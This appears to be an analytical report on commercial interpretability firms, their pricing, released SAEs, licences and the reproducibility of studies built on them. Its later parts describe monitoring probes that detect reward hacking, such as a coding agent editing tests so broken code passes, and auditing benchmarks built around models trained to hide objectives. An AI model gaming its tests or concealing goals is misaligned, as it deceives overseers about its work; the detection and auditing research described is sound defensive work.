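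The price mostly reflects how long the agent works. An agent that spends hours on an experiment makes many calls to a large language model, and Goodfire presumably has to pay Anthropic or OpenAI for each call, because Silico's agent runs only on their models. Balsam says Goodfire isn't making significant money on individual subscriptions. He argues that customers get things an ordinary coding agent lacks, such as software for studying trillion-parameter models and the instructions Goodfire's researchers have written into the agent's prompts.

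Most of the evidence that Silico works comes from Goodfire. Balsam says that in a one-day internal hackathon, staff used it to build state-of-the-art classifiers for biological risks in protein models, and to remove half the parameters from some models without hurting performance. Outside Goodfire, Cameron Berg, who studies whether AI models can report on their own internal states, has used it to test whether a model detects concepts inserted into its activations. Prime Intellect is using it to automate part of its model training. None of this is a controlled comparison with a cheaper agent such as Claude Code, which would be the most useful test for anyone deciding whether to pay.

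### Did safety researchers get a discount?

The launch interview and its show notes differ on whether Goodfire's grants for researchers had started. In his introduction, the host, Nathan Labenz, says that Goodfire will "soon" introduce special pricing and grants for safety and alignment researchers, and that he plans to apply. The show notes describe a grant programme for life-sciences and AI safety researchers as already running, along with a half-price offer for the first two months.

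By September 2026 Goodfire's website also had a "Get Access" button that led to a research access page, separate from the demo request button, so some route for researchers probably existed by then. It is unclear how large the grants are, how many researchers have received one, or whether the special price differs from the temporary half-price offer. At half price, a seat still costs $500 a month, which would have bought about 263 million tokens on Ember's 70B model.

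Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, a customer has access to Silico only for the period on its order form and generally can't pass that access to anyone else. The terms also define a category called Workflow Data, which covers the agent's tool calls, intermediate results, analyses and reports. The customer's own materials are excluded unless they appear in prompts or results. An engineer who pasted details of an unreleased model into a prompt could therefore put those details into Workflow Data. A company with a confidential model would want to settle what Goodfire may do with that data before using Silico.

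Balsam says Goodfire adds its own safeguards to the model providers' safeguards, including AI judges and monitors that read activations. He is fairly relaxed about users removing refusal behaviour from an 8-billion-parameter open model, but much less so about users doing it to a multi-trillion-parameter agent with access to a GPU cluster.

### Research engagements

Goodfire's most expensive offer is a research engagement, in which its engineers work on a customer's model. Labenz says these engagements "can easily reach 7 figures". He doesn't name a customer who paid that much, and Goodfire doesn't publish prices for them, so his figure is best read as a well-informed estimate.

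Goodfire's standard contracts resemble those of a consultancy. Under its *Pilot Agreement*, the customer names an employee as the main contact and gives Goodfire timely access to the customer's premises, staff, software and equipment. The customer may use Goodfire's software only for internal evaluation. Under the *Master Services Agreement*, Goodfire keeps the rights to its services and any intellectual property that comes with them, but not to the customer's data. Customers pay to use the tools and can't republish them. Who owns a new finding about the customer's model probably depends on the individual contract.

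Goodfire has published something from several of its partnerships, though it seldom says whether the partner paid. The clearest commercial case is Rakuten, which wanted to detect personal information, such as names and addresses, before its systems sent text to outside providers. Goodfire built probes on SAE features that check each token as the model runs. It could not train them on real customer data, so it used synthetic data and had to make sure the probes still worked on real text in both English and Japanese. It also had to deal with tokens that didn't line up with the words a person would mark as private. Goodfire's write-up, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, lets other companies learn from the method, but it is unclear whether they can download the probes.

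Goodfire and the Arc Institute released much more from their partnership, including the SAE for Evo 2, the viewer for its features and a paper in *Nature*. Arc is a nonprofit that wanted other biologists to use its model, so it had good reason to share the results. The work may have been closer to an academic collaboration than a sale.

On 9 September 2025, Goodfire announced a collaboration on genomic medicine, evidently with the Mayo Clinic, which The Cognitive Revolution lists as Goodfire's clinical collaborator. A later Goodfire publication on a related subject explains predictions for 4.2 million genetic variants. Goodfire makes these predictions from Evo 2's internal representations and says they match or beat the best existing methods. It is unclear how much of that work used Mayo's expertise or data.

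The Alzheimer's partner was Prima Mente, which built a model of the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Goodfire says it found a new class of biomarkers, measurable signs that could help detect the disease, by studying what the model had learned. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Other researchers may dispute "first" and "major", and the biomarkers would need to work in new groups of patients before doctors could rely on them.

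Goodfire also says it helped an unnamed robotics team trace unstable behaviour to brittle features in the team's model. The approach may be useful for robots, but readers can't check the result or ask the customer about it. Balsam says Goodfire has published nearly all of its research. Even if that is true, outsiders can't count the engagements that led to no publication.

### How much each product could bring in

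A rough calculation shows how differently these products scale. Take an Ember customer who uses the 70B model at the full cap, day and night, for 30 days:

50,000 tokens × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 30 days = 2.16 billion tokens

2,160 million-token units × $1.90 ≈ $4,100

The customer would pay about as much as a company with four Silico seats. The same use of the 8B model would cost about $760. This assumes that the reported prices and cap are right, that Goodfire gave no discounts and did not raise the cap, and that the customer used the API nonstop. Hardly any customer would do that, so $4,100 is close to the most Goodfire could have earned from one customer in a month on the default terms.

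| Product | Reported price | What it would take to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ember, 8B model | $0.35 per million tokens | About 109 customers at the cap for a year |
| Ember, 70B model | $1.90 per million tokens | About 20 customers at the cap for a year |
| Silico | $1,000 per seat per month | About 83 seats for a year |
| Research engagement | Can reach seven figures | One |

These figures are revenues, and the costs differ a lot. Llama 3.3 70B needs at least two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. If a GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, two of them cost $3,600 over 30 days, which would use up most of the $4,100. Many customers can share the same GPUs, so a busy service could have had a much better margin, but Goodfire would have paid the $3,600 even if few customers used it. An engagement has little of this hardware risk, but it takes up the limited time of highly paid researchers. Silico's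 agent costs Goodfire money whenever it runs.

One large engagement brings in as much as 20 Ember customers could have paid in a year of non-stop use, which suggests that Goodfire could easily have replaced the API's revenue. The comparison doesn't show why Goodfire closed the API, since nobody outside the company knows how many customers Ember had or what it cost to run.

Goodfire may also see the products as supporting each other. Labenz asked Balsam whether selling the company's know-how through Silico would reduce demand for the seven-figure contracts. Balsam expects demand for both, because he thinks that better research agents will still need skilled people to direct them, and that Goodfire has the most skilled people for this work.

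### Monitoring probes on Baseten

Goodfire's newest products are monitoring probes, small tools that run alongside a model, similar to what Ember offered. In October 2026 Goodfire made them available on Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for other businesses. Baseten was already a Silico customer and had been using it to look for ways to reduce the memory a model needs during long conversations.

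Goodfire published the research behind the probes a month earlier, in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking is getting a good score by exploiting how a task is marked instead of doing the task. A coding agent might edit the tests so that its broken program passes. The researchers found a clear signal in models' activations that accompanies this behaviour, and trained probes to detect it while the model runs. The probes can work whether or not the model "knows" what it is doing in the ordinary sense.

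The usual alternative to a probe is to have a second AI model judge what the first one wrote. A probe takes less computation because it uses activations that the first model has already produced. Because it needs access to those activations, a business can attach a probe to an open-weight model or to its own model on Baseten, but not to a closed model that it reaches through another company's API.

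Monitoring 1,500 agent sessions reportedly costs $51 with the probes, about a fifth of the $233 for the alternative, apparently an AI judge. It isn't clear whether $51 is what a customer pays or what the computing costs. Goodfire claims a much larger saving for an earlier project on reducing hallucinations, where it put its own method at about a ninetieth of the cost of an AI judge, but the two figures are for different jobs.

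The probes reportedly catch 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flag 8.7% of safe ones. Nobody outside the companies appears to have checked these figures. The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common bad sessions are. If 1% of the 1,500 sessions are bad, the probes catch about 14 of the 15 but also flag around 129 safe ones, so nine in ten alerts are false. If 20% are bad, they catch 282 and wrongly flag 104, so most alerts are correct.

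False alarms at that rate would be a serious problem if each alert shut down the agent, but less of one if the customer used the probes as a first pass. In the 1% case, sending only the 143 flagged sessions to the AI judge would add about $22, for a total of $73. That would save the customer more than two-thirds of the $233, and the judge could throw out many of the false alarms. The bad session that the probes missed would still go undetected.

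## What have other venture-funded interpretability firms shared or kept?

Goodfire has raised an unusually large amount, $207 million across three announced rounds. Guide Labs, which trains language models meant to be interpretable from the start, has raised a $9 million seed round. Tilde Research, which began with SAEs for other companies' models, has raised $8 million. Both smaller firms have put weights and code online but left some parts out.

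What these firms can release depends largely on whose model they interpret. Tilde's first SAEs describe Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can already download, so Tilde could publish these dictionaries without giving away a model of its own. Guide Labs built its dictionary into a model it trained itself. The dictionary is useless without the rest of that model, so Guide Labs had to share its main product in order to share the dictionary.

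### Tilde and the regex problem

Tilde started in 2024 with $8 million from Khosla Ventures, according to Contrary Research. Khosla led the round, and Bain Capital Ventures, Forgepoint Capital and some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also invested, according to *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates*, a page by the news aggregator Distill Intelligence.

In December 2024, a week before Goodfire launched Ember, Tilde released Sieve, a pipeline for using SAEs to control one narrow behaviour of a model. The test case came from Benchify, a startup that used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. Benchify wanted tests without regular expressions (regexes), compact patterns for matching text, but the models kept using them.

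Benchify had apparently tried and abandoned both better prompts and a second model that rewrote the tests. When the prompt was stricter about regexes, the model broke some other instruction. Tilde instead found SAE features that fire when the model is writing a regex. Its code measures the strength of those few features as the model runs and shifts the activations along their directions by a corresponding amount. This takes less compute than running the whole SAE, and it mostly leaves the activations unchanged when the model isn't about to write a regex. Tilde reported that its method worked better than steering with probes trained on examples its researchers had collected.

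Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, wrote in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that if Tilde's result held up, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem someone had run into in practice. He was surprised that steering had fewer side effects than a careful prompt, and guessed that larger models would follow the instructions without steering. He put the chance at about 30% that Tilde had been unlucky with its probe data, and that probes trained on better examples would have beaten the SAE. Others in the discussion asked why Benchify couldn't just detect regexes in the output and regenerate those passages, which needs no interpretability.

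At the time of that discussion, Benchify had not put the system into production because it was busy with other parts of its software. Tilde's demonstration also ran on a standard research library that is probably too slow for a commercial service. So Sieve was a promising case study of a real problem, but it wasn't yet evidence that a customer would pay for the solution.

Tilde published the SAEs in a Hugging Face repository called *sieve_coding*. They cover layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and keep either the 64 or the 512 strongest features for each token. Tilde names the two datasets of Python code and instructions it used for training, and a separate code repository shows how to use the SAEs. The files have an MIT licence, but users must log in and share their contact details to download them. This is a small obstacle, and a company might find a list of interested developers useful.

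Training took around nine hours on an A100, a common data-centre GPU, which comes to about $23 at $2.50 an hour. Tilde warns that the SAEs are too specialised for general use, and a saved copy of the page shows only five downloads in the previous month. A firm gives up very little by publishing SAEs like these. It was harder to notice that Benchify's problem suited the method and to find the right features.

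### From SAEs to training models

Contrary Research reported that by August 2025 Tilde's focus had shifted to infrastructure that spreads the cost of training interpretability tools, such as "activation data engines". An activation data engine is software that manages stored activations so that many SAEs can train on one recording. A team training a single SAE can delete activations as soon as it has used them, but to compare twenty settings it has to either run Llama again each time or store the activations and read them back quickly. For Sieve's three layers and billion tokens, the activations alone would take about 25 TB.

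Tilde has since broadened its work further. Its undated job advertisement, *ML Researcher (Internship and Full-time)*, describes a "moonshot AI lab" that works on interpretability, new architectures and the science of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a language model). New researchers would study how large models work in order to improve them. Distill Intelligence also lists an open-source release called MoMoE, software for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. MoMoE reportedly cuts memory use by up to 90%.

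MoMoE could save other AI developers money, so Tilde was still giving away useful code as its focus changed. But MoMoE is not an interpretability tool, and the old Sieve files are more useful for studying how a model works internally. If Tilde starts making its money from better models, its findings about how models work could become trade secrets. It is unclear what Tilde sells now, or whether it has kept any such findings private.

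### How Guide Labs builds concepts into a model

Julius Adebayo founded Guide Labs. Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*, a report on the company's $9 million round, lists Initialized Capital, Tectonic Ventures and Y Combinator among the investors. The company's website, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, names the same three.

Guide Labs was founded on the view that Goodfire and Tilde are wrong to start from a finished model and try to explain it. In an essay revised in March 2026, it compares that approach to reading tea leaves. It cites experiments in which partly random SAEs did as well as trained ones on several standard tests, and others in which SAEs learned different features when researchers changed only the random starting point. Guide Labs has an interest in this argument because it sells an alternative, but other research groups ran the experiments. If their results hold, a published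 dictionary is less useful than it seems, because it may partly describe the SAE instead of the model.

Guide Labs instead chooses the concepts before training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how the company built a concept library called Atlas. The company used software to write hundreds of millions of free-form tags for millions of documents, then merged the tags into about 33,000 concepts. It then trained another model to apply the concepts to text, and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens. Guide Labs' language model, Steerling-8B, learned to recognise these concepts while learning to predict text.

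Just before Steerling chooses a token, it splits its internal representation into three parts:

h ≈ k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions of a few known concepts, and u does the same job for about 101,000 further concepts that the model worked out without labels. The remainder, ε, is a correction for whatever the concepts miss. Steerling then scores each possible next token y by multiplying the sum by a list of weights W for that token:

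score(y) = Σ aᵢ (W · eᵢ) + W · u + W · ε

where aᵢ is the strength of known concept i and eᵢ is its direction. Nothing happens between the concepts and the scores except addition and multiplication by fixed weights, so each concept's contribution can be read off exactly.

Suppose the word "whale" has a score of 9, of which 4 comes from the concept "Marine Sea Life", and "lion" has a score of 7, none of it from that concept. If the user sets "Marine Sea Life" to zero, "whale" drops to 5 and "lion" has the higher score. An SAE for the middle of an ordinary model can't divide a word's score by concept this cleanly, because later layers can use a feature in ways that can't be read from its direction. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, for example, reads layer 50 of 80, which leaves 30 layers after it.

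However, the exact account covers only the last step. It shows that "Marine Sea Life" added 4 points to "whale", but not why the billions of parameters before that step gave the concept its strength. The account is also incomplete because some concepts have no labels. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts, but that figure includes concepts the model learned on its own, so the share from concepts people named in advance must be smaller.

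Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module, and found that the module made them slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with model size. The module makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters. On average, Steerling scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These are the company's own results. They are respectable for a startup with $9 million, but a customer who only wants the best 8B model would choose another one.

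### What came with Steerling-8B

Guide Labs released the weights of Steerling's base model, and code to run it, on 23 February 2026. A base model continues a text and hasn't yet been trained further to act as a chatbot. Steerling needs about 18 GB of memory, so it fits on a high-end gaming graphics card, which makes it much easier to study than DeepSeek R1 or Llama 3.3 70B. Because the concepts are part of the model, anyone who downloads the weights also gets the dictionary of concepts.

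The code matters more for Steerling than it did for Goodfire's SAEs. Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of blank tokens and fills them in, highest-confidence predictions first. The most widely used software library for open models doesn't support this design, so the weights would be hard to use without Guide Labs' own package.

The package can generate text, show which concepts contributed to it, and steer those concepts. According to its documentation, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, as of April 2026 it had no code for training or fine-tuning and no way to trace an output to the training data. Guide Labs invited people who wanted any of these features to contact it. It had also promised, but not yet published, a guide to finding the number of the concept one wants to steer among the model's 33,732.

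Guide Labs released the code under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use, but provided the weights only "for research and evaluation purposes". Commercial users of the weights had to contact the company. *Can You See What's Inside?*, a review by the Japanese software firm Classmethod, lists the model's licence simply as Apache 2.0. A developer who relied on that could build a product on weights they had no clear right to use.

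Guide Labs says it was still reviewing the terms of its training data, some of which came from other companies' models with their own licences. That is a plausible reason for caution, but the restriction also lets the company charge for commercial use later. Steerling's weights came with tighter terms than Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which have an MIT licence.

Tracing outputs to training data may be missing for a more practical reason, the size of the search index. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* describes searching all 1.35 trillion training tokens, divided into 11 billion chunks. If the index held 1,024 numbers for each chunk, at two bytes each, it would take up about 22 TB, over a thousand times as much as the model. The search finds the passages closest in meaning to Steerling's output. Those are good places to look for the source of an error, but a close match doesn't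 prove that the passage caused the output.

### Clarity

In June 2026 Guide Labs opened Clarity, a website where invited users can chat with Steerling. Plant and Guo (2026) say in *Introducing Clarity* that the site runs a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions. In April, the only mention of such a version in the public package's documentation was "Stay tuned". It is unclear whether Guide Labs has since released that version's weights, but no title in the company's list of posts up to 29 October 2026 mentions a release.

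Clarity also lets users search the training data, which the package does not, and has a search box for concepts. A user who asks about African fauna can look up "marine", choose "Marine Sea Life", turn it up and get an answer about fish. In another example, Steerling describes a computer scientist as a man, and the description becomes gender-neutral when the user suppresses the concept "Person-Role Nouns". Guide Labs concludes that people can now be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring. One gender-neutral description is weak evidence for that, since a model can avoid "he" and still rank women's applications lower.

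Guide Labs concedes that a better prompt can often have the same effect as turning a concept up. It expects suppressing a concept to be more useful, because a prompt that forbids something is less reliable. The company announced no price at launch, and it asks businesses that want interpretable models for their own fields to contact it about partnerships.

Guide Labs' arrangement looks like open core. The basic model is free for research, while the more convenient model and the additional tools run on the company's machines. Goodfire did something similar in early 2025, when it gave away SAEs and kept the labels on Ember. With Guide Labs, though, a researcher who loses access to Clarity still has a complete model with the concepts inside it.

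### Can outsiders correct Steerling by steering it?

Because the weights were public, other people could test the claim that users can fix Steerling's behaviour by editing its concepts. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave it 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged 144 of these to be dangerous (a drug interaction, for example), and Steerling detected 51 of them.

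The main steering test used 132 physician-written dangerous cases. Before steering, Steerling caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers picked 20 concepts associated with that kind of hazard and set them to various strengths. Turning the concepts off gave the best result, which would be unexpected if they represented danger. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong, so Steerling ended up catching 39. This was no better than turning off random concepts, which corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong.

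This is limited evidence. The researchers tested the base model, which had not been trained to answer questions, and judged its replies by looking for keywords, such as those for an emergency. They apparently let it pick words partly at random, so some answers might have changed anyway. They chose the concepts by statistics rather than by name, and they describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, although Atlas covers web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. The instruction-tuned model in Clarity might do better, but someone outside Guide Labs would have to check.

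The same study doesn't help the case for SAEs either. Steering Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B with SAE features neither corrected any errors nor introduced new ones. But Basu and colleagues had trained that SAE on only 62,662 tokens, compared with a billion for Tilde's, and it was barely sparse, with about 1,455 of its 16,384 features active on a typical token. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how a well-made SAE would perform.

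The simplest method worked best. The researchers averaged Qwen's activations over the dangerous cases the model had caught, subtracted the average over those it had missed, and pushed the model along the resulting direction. At high strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. It brought no improvement at low strength. These counts cover only dangerous cases, so a hospital would also need to know how many harmless cases the model began to call urgent.

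### Wisent, Reticular and Martian

Wisent, founded in 2025, sells something close to that simple method. Contrary Research says that it raised between £250,000 and £500,000 from Entrepreneur First and Transpose, and that its tools let developers inspect a model's activations and change its behaviour. The tools learn from small sets of contrasting examples. In its most basic form, the calculation is:

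v = average activation on wanted examples − average activation on unwanted examples

For a model with 4,096 numbers per layer, v takes up only 8 KB, so there is no large dictionary to publish or withhold. Anyone with suitable examples and an open model can compute a new v in minutes, so a firm that works this way has to earn its money from the software around it, its choice of examples, or help with putting the result into production. It would lose little by publishing the basic code, but Contrary Research's short description doesn't cover whether Wisent has done so.

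Reticular, founded in 2024, interprets protein models. It trained SAEs on ESM2-3B, the model underneath ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Reticular uses Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange features in nested groups, like Russian dolls. The smallest group must roughly reconstruct the activations by itself, and each larger group must reconstruct them more accurately. This is meant to keep broad concepts from splitting into many narrow ones as the dictionary grows.

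Reticular could use these features to change a predicted structure's solvent accessibility (how much of the protein is exposed to the surrounding water) without changing the sequence. Like Goodfire with Evo 2, Reticular didn't build the underlying model, so it could share its SAEs without sharing a model of its own. It has built web-based tools for viewing its results. Contrary Research gives no funding figure for Reticular and doesn't say whether the SAEs are available to download.

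Martian has released code for a steering method called K-Steering. Its guide, *K-Steering How It Works*, explains how to copy the code from GitHub and offers example scripts and a notebook that runs in a browser. Users train their own steering models and run them on their own machines, so the code is more useful than a hosted demonstration for someone who wants to try the method. It should also keep working if Martian stops supporting it. The guide doesn't cover the company's funding or what it charges for.

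### The firms compared

As in the table of Goodfire's releases, "unclear" doesn't mean withheld.

| Firm | Reported funding | Model it interprets | Weights | Code | Labels | Hosted or on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | $8 million | Llama 3.1 8B, by Meta | SAEs, MIT licence, contact details required | Sieve examples; MoMoE | Unclear | Unclear |
| Guide Labs | $9 million | Its own Steerling-8B | Base model with concepts, for research and evaluation | Running and steering the model, Apache 2.0; no training code | Concept search in Clarity; guide promised for the public package | Clarity, commercial licence, tracing to training data |
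| Martian | Unclear | Models that users supply | Unclear | K-Steering | Not applicable | Unclear |
| Wisent | £250,000–£500,000 | Other developers' models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | API for changing behaviour |
| Reticular | Unclear | ESM2-3B | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Web-based viewing tools |

Only Tilde and Guide Labs can be compared with Goodfire part by part. Both published weights that outsiders can use, and Guide Labs, like Goodfire, kept some of the more convenient tools on its own service. Goodfire's mix of free files and restricted services is therefore not unusual, but two firms are too few to establish what is normal. Martian is only partly classified, and CTGT, which sells businesses control over how their models behave, is unclassified. Wisent and Reticular can't be classified from a few lines in a profile of their competitor, and either may have public repositories.

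## What do outside researchers gain from a release and lose when a service closes?

Goodfire deprecated Ember in February 2026 but left its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B publicly available to download. Researchers who had used both could then repeat only some of their work. A study from AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, shows which kinds of work can still be repeated.

### A model that talks itself out of steering

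McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied what happens when steering pulls a model away from the question. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, but then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability.

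The researchers asked five models 38 how-to questions, steered each answer with an unrelated feature, and had Claude 4.5 Haiku score the results. Llama 3.3 70B started its answer again in 7.4% of 4,877 cases. Its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of all its answers (about 185), compared with less than 1% for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 answers.

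Llama doesn't seem to need to detect the steering to restart, because off-topic text in its own response was enough to trigger a restart. When the researchers pasted off-topic openings into an unsteered copy, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in matched steered runs.

They also looked for features that contribute to the restarts. Ember's contrastive search found 26 candidates, and switching all 26 off reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features that were about as active did not reduce them. On 20 new questions they report reductions of 30–45%, but the counts are tiny. Switching off all 26 features there reduced the rate they report from 5.0% to 3.8%, which is a drop from about 12 answers to about 9.

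The download let AE Studio do things that Ember's controls did not offer. For example, the researchers took feature directions from layer 50, where Goodfire had trained the SAE, and applied them at layer 33 because this produced clearer self-corrections. They admit that choosing a layer this way could bias the results. The study may also be less independent than it looks, since the name of one author, Murat Cubuktepe, appears on Goodfire's post about the SAE.

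### Repeating the study today

A second team could go about it like this:

1. Download Llama 3.3 70B, the SAE and AE Studio's code, and rent the two GPUs that the model needs, for about $5 an hour.
2. Choose the distracting features. For each question, drop the 100 features that are most active in the model's normal answers, which the team can recompute from the weights. Then drop the half with the most abstract labels. Neuronpedia's labels would do for this, though they would keep a somewhat different half.
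3. Set a strength, b, for each feature (the α of the steering formula given earlier). The team tries a value of b, grades some answers, and adjusts b until first attempts average 30 out of 100.
4. Generate about 4,900 answers and grade them with the judge prompt printed in the paper. Claude 4.5 Haiku is a closed service too, but the researchers tried four other judges, including the open-weight Qwen3-32B, and all of them ranked Llama 3.3 70B first.
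5. Switch off the 26 features by subtracting each one's current contribution from the activations. The paper lists their index numbers, which evidently match the columns of the downloaded file.
6. Repeat the search that found the 26 features.

The first five steps should work. If the finding is sound, the rate of successful restarts in a run of the same size should be between 3.3% and 4.3%, allowing only for sampling error.

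The team gets stuck at the sixth step. AE Studio had paired each question with its own answer and then with another question's answer, and used Ember to find which features differed between the two sets. Anyone can make the same pairs and average each feature's activation, but Ember's rule for ranking the features became unavailable when the service closed. A simple home-made search would probably return a different list, because when McKenzie and colleagues measured the 26 features, only 14 were clearly more active on the mismatched answers.

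The second team can repeat most of the study because the index numbers were published. Without them, the team could show that the model resists steering but could not test the same 26 features.

### A study that ran on the API

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) depended much more on Goodfire's API. The researchers, also at AE Studio, told Llama 3.3 70B to keep its focus on focus itself and then asked whether it was conscious. In each trial they turned two to four features for deception and role-play up or down together. The model said yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down and in 16% with them turned up. The same steering produced no such claims after any of three control prompts, one of which had the model write a history of Rome.

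Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences, since turning down its role-play features made it deny them less. They don't claim that it is conscious. In support, they report a truthfulness score of 0.44 on a standard set of 817 questions with the features turned down, compared with 0.20 with them turned up. But both scores come from steered models, and in Goodfire's pirate demonstration factual accuracy fell as steering got stronger, so part of the gap may be damage from turning the features up.

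A second team would want to test this with random features, but the main text identifies its features by Ember's labels, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". The team couldn't tell from a label which of the roughly 65,000 columns to use, and Neuronpedia's replacement labels are worded differently.

The team would also have to work out what a strength of 0.6 meant on Ember. In AE Studio's later study, the number b multiplies the feature's direction directly, and its useful range varies a lot between features. The team could use Goodfire's pirate example for a rough conversion, by finding the value of b at which an answer about the Andromeda Galaxy turns fully into pirate speech and treating that value as 0.5 on Ember. But the conversion would fail for the deception features if Ember scaled each feature differently. Six index numbers and Ember's scaling rule would solve most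 of these problems.

Some features may be missing from the download. In the post introducing the API's SAEs, McGrath and colleagues say Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features for the 70B model and about 30% for the 8B model. Both figures include "dead" features that never fire. For the 70B model, that would be roughly 2,300 features, and a safety researcher might want the harmful ones among them.

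The November 2024 hackathon raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it took place two months before Goodfire released any weights. Participants who kept only their code have calls to a service that no longer exists, but any who wrote down feature numbers could try them in the downloaded SAE, if the numbering stayed the same.

### What others built on the download

Before Ember closed, Neuronpedia had already replaced much of it. On 22 November 2025, Neuronpedia enabled steering with Goodfire's SAE and searches for the features most active on a given prompt. Researchers without GPUs could still use the SAE there in July 2026. Neuronpedia may also close one day, but anyone can export copies of its labels and feature pages.

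Few people downloaded the free files directly. In September 2026, Goodfire's page showed 55 downloads for the 70B SAE and 64 for the 8B one, and neither SAE had been updated since January 2025. A single group's servers could account for this many downloads, though the counts exclude people who use the SAE through Neuronpedia.

One of the more ambitious uses is in *AuditBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of uncovering hidden behaviours in AI models. An AI agent investigates a model trained to hide something. One of the agent's tools runs the model on 50 prompts and records the 50 strongest features for each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removes features that concern only grammar or formatting, and tokens whose features don't fit together. The agent receives the remaining tokens and features, with Goodfire's features described in words.

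The labels are part of the experiment here, because if a second team used Neuronpedia's labels instead, its agent would read different evidence about the same activations and might reach a different verdict. Anyone who publishes a study of this kind should therefore publish the labels too.

Open test models help in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to build a copy of an Anthropic test model with a hidden objective. They released the copy with its training data and tools, and invited others to study it further. *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a small follow-up study of that model.

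### How much is a feature dictionary worth?

AE Studio could have reached its main finding without an SAE. McKenzie and colleagues repeated the test with directions made from the activations for random Wikipedia articles, and the model successfully restarted in 3.6% of 278 answers, almost the same as with SAE features. The SAE was a convenient source of labelled distractions, but it was essential only for finding and switching off the 26 features.

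Other researchers have been asking for some time whether SAEs beat simpler tools. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, though the company still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

A more basic worry is that a dictionary can look good without containing the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, trained four kinds of SAE on them, and counted how many of the features each kind recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four kinds reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The TopK kind, which keeps a fixed number of features for each token, recovered 43% of the true features. The other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

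Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs they had trained with one part fixed at random values or kept close to them. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing specific facts. These are probably the experiments that Guide Labs cites against SAEs.

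"Partly random" covers a lot of learning, however. The version that came closest to ordinary SAEs lets each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.) Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned:

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, one of the models tested, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very strong match. Good scores for these SAEs therefore don't show that ordinary ones learn nothing, but they do show that the usual scores can't distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one, which is Korznikov and colleagues' main claim. Such scores are thus of little help in choosing between two released SAEs.

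Goodfire's SAE for DeepSeek R1 is a TopK, the kind that did best on the artificial test. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of features kept rose from 20 to 50. Goodfire's SAE for Evo 2 is a BatchTopK, one of the kinds that did badly on the first test, yet some of its features match known genomic elements, which is better evidence than any interpretability score. A partly random SAE for Evo 2 would be the natural control.

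Simpler methods have often outperformed SAEs at steering a model towards a known goal. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Averaging activations over examples and subtracting scored 84.5, while doing the same with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In classification, SAEs do well against weak baselines, but much of their advantage disappears when the simpler method can also use the activations from every token.

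Poor choice of features explains some of the disappointing results with steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three small models. Of any two SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better only about 65% of the time (a rank correlation of 0.298). The researchers then chose features by how much strengthening each one changed the model's confidence in its next word, which raised steering scores by about half over the best earlier method. Their method needs the weights but no labels, so it could partly make up for the loss of Ember's search. It finds features with a strong effect, but somebody still has to check what that effect is.

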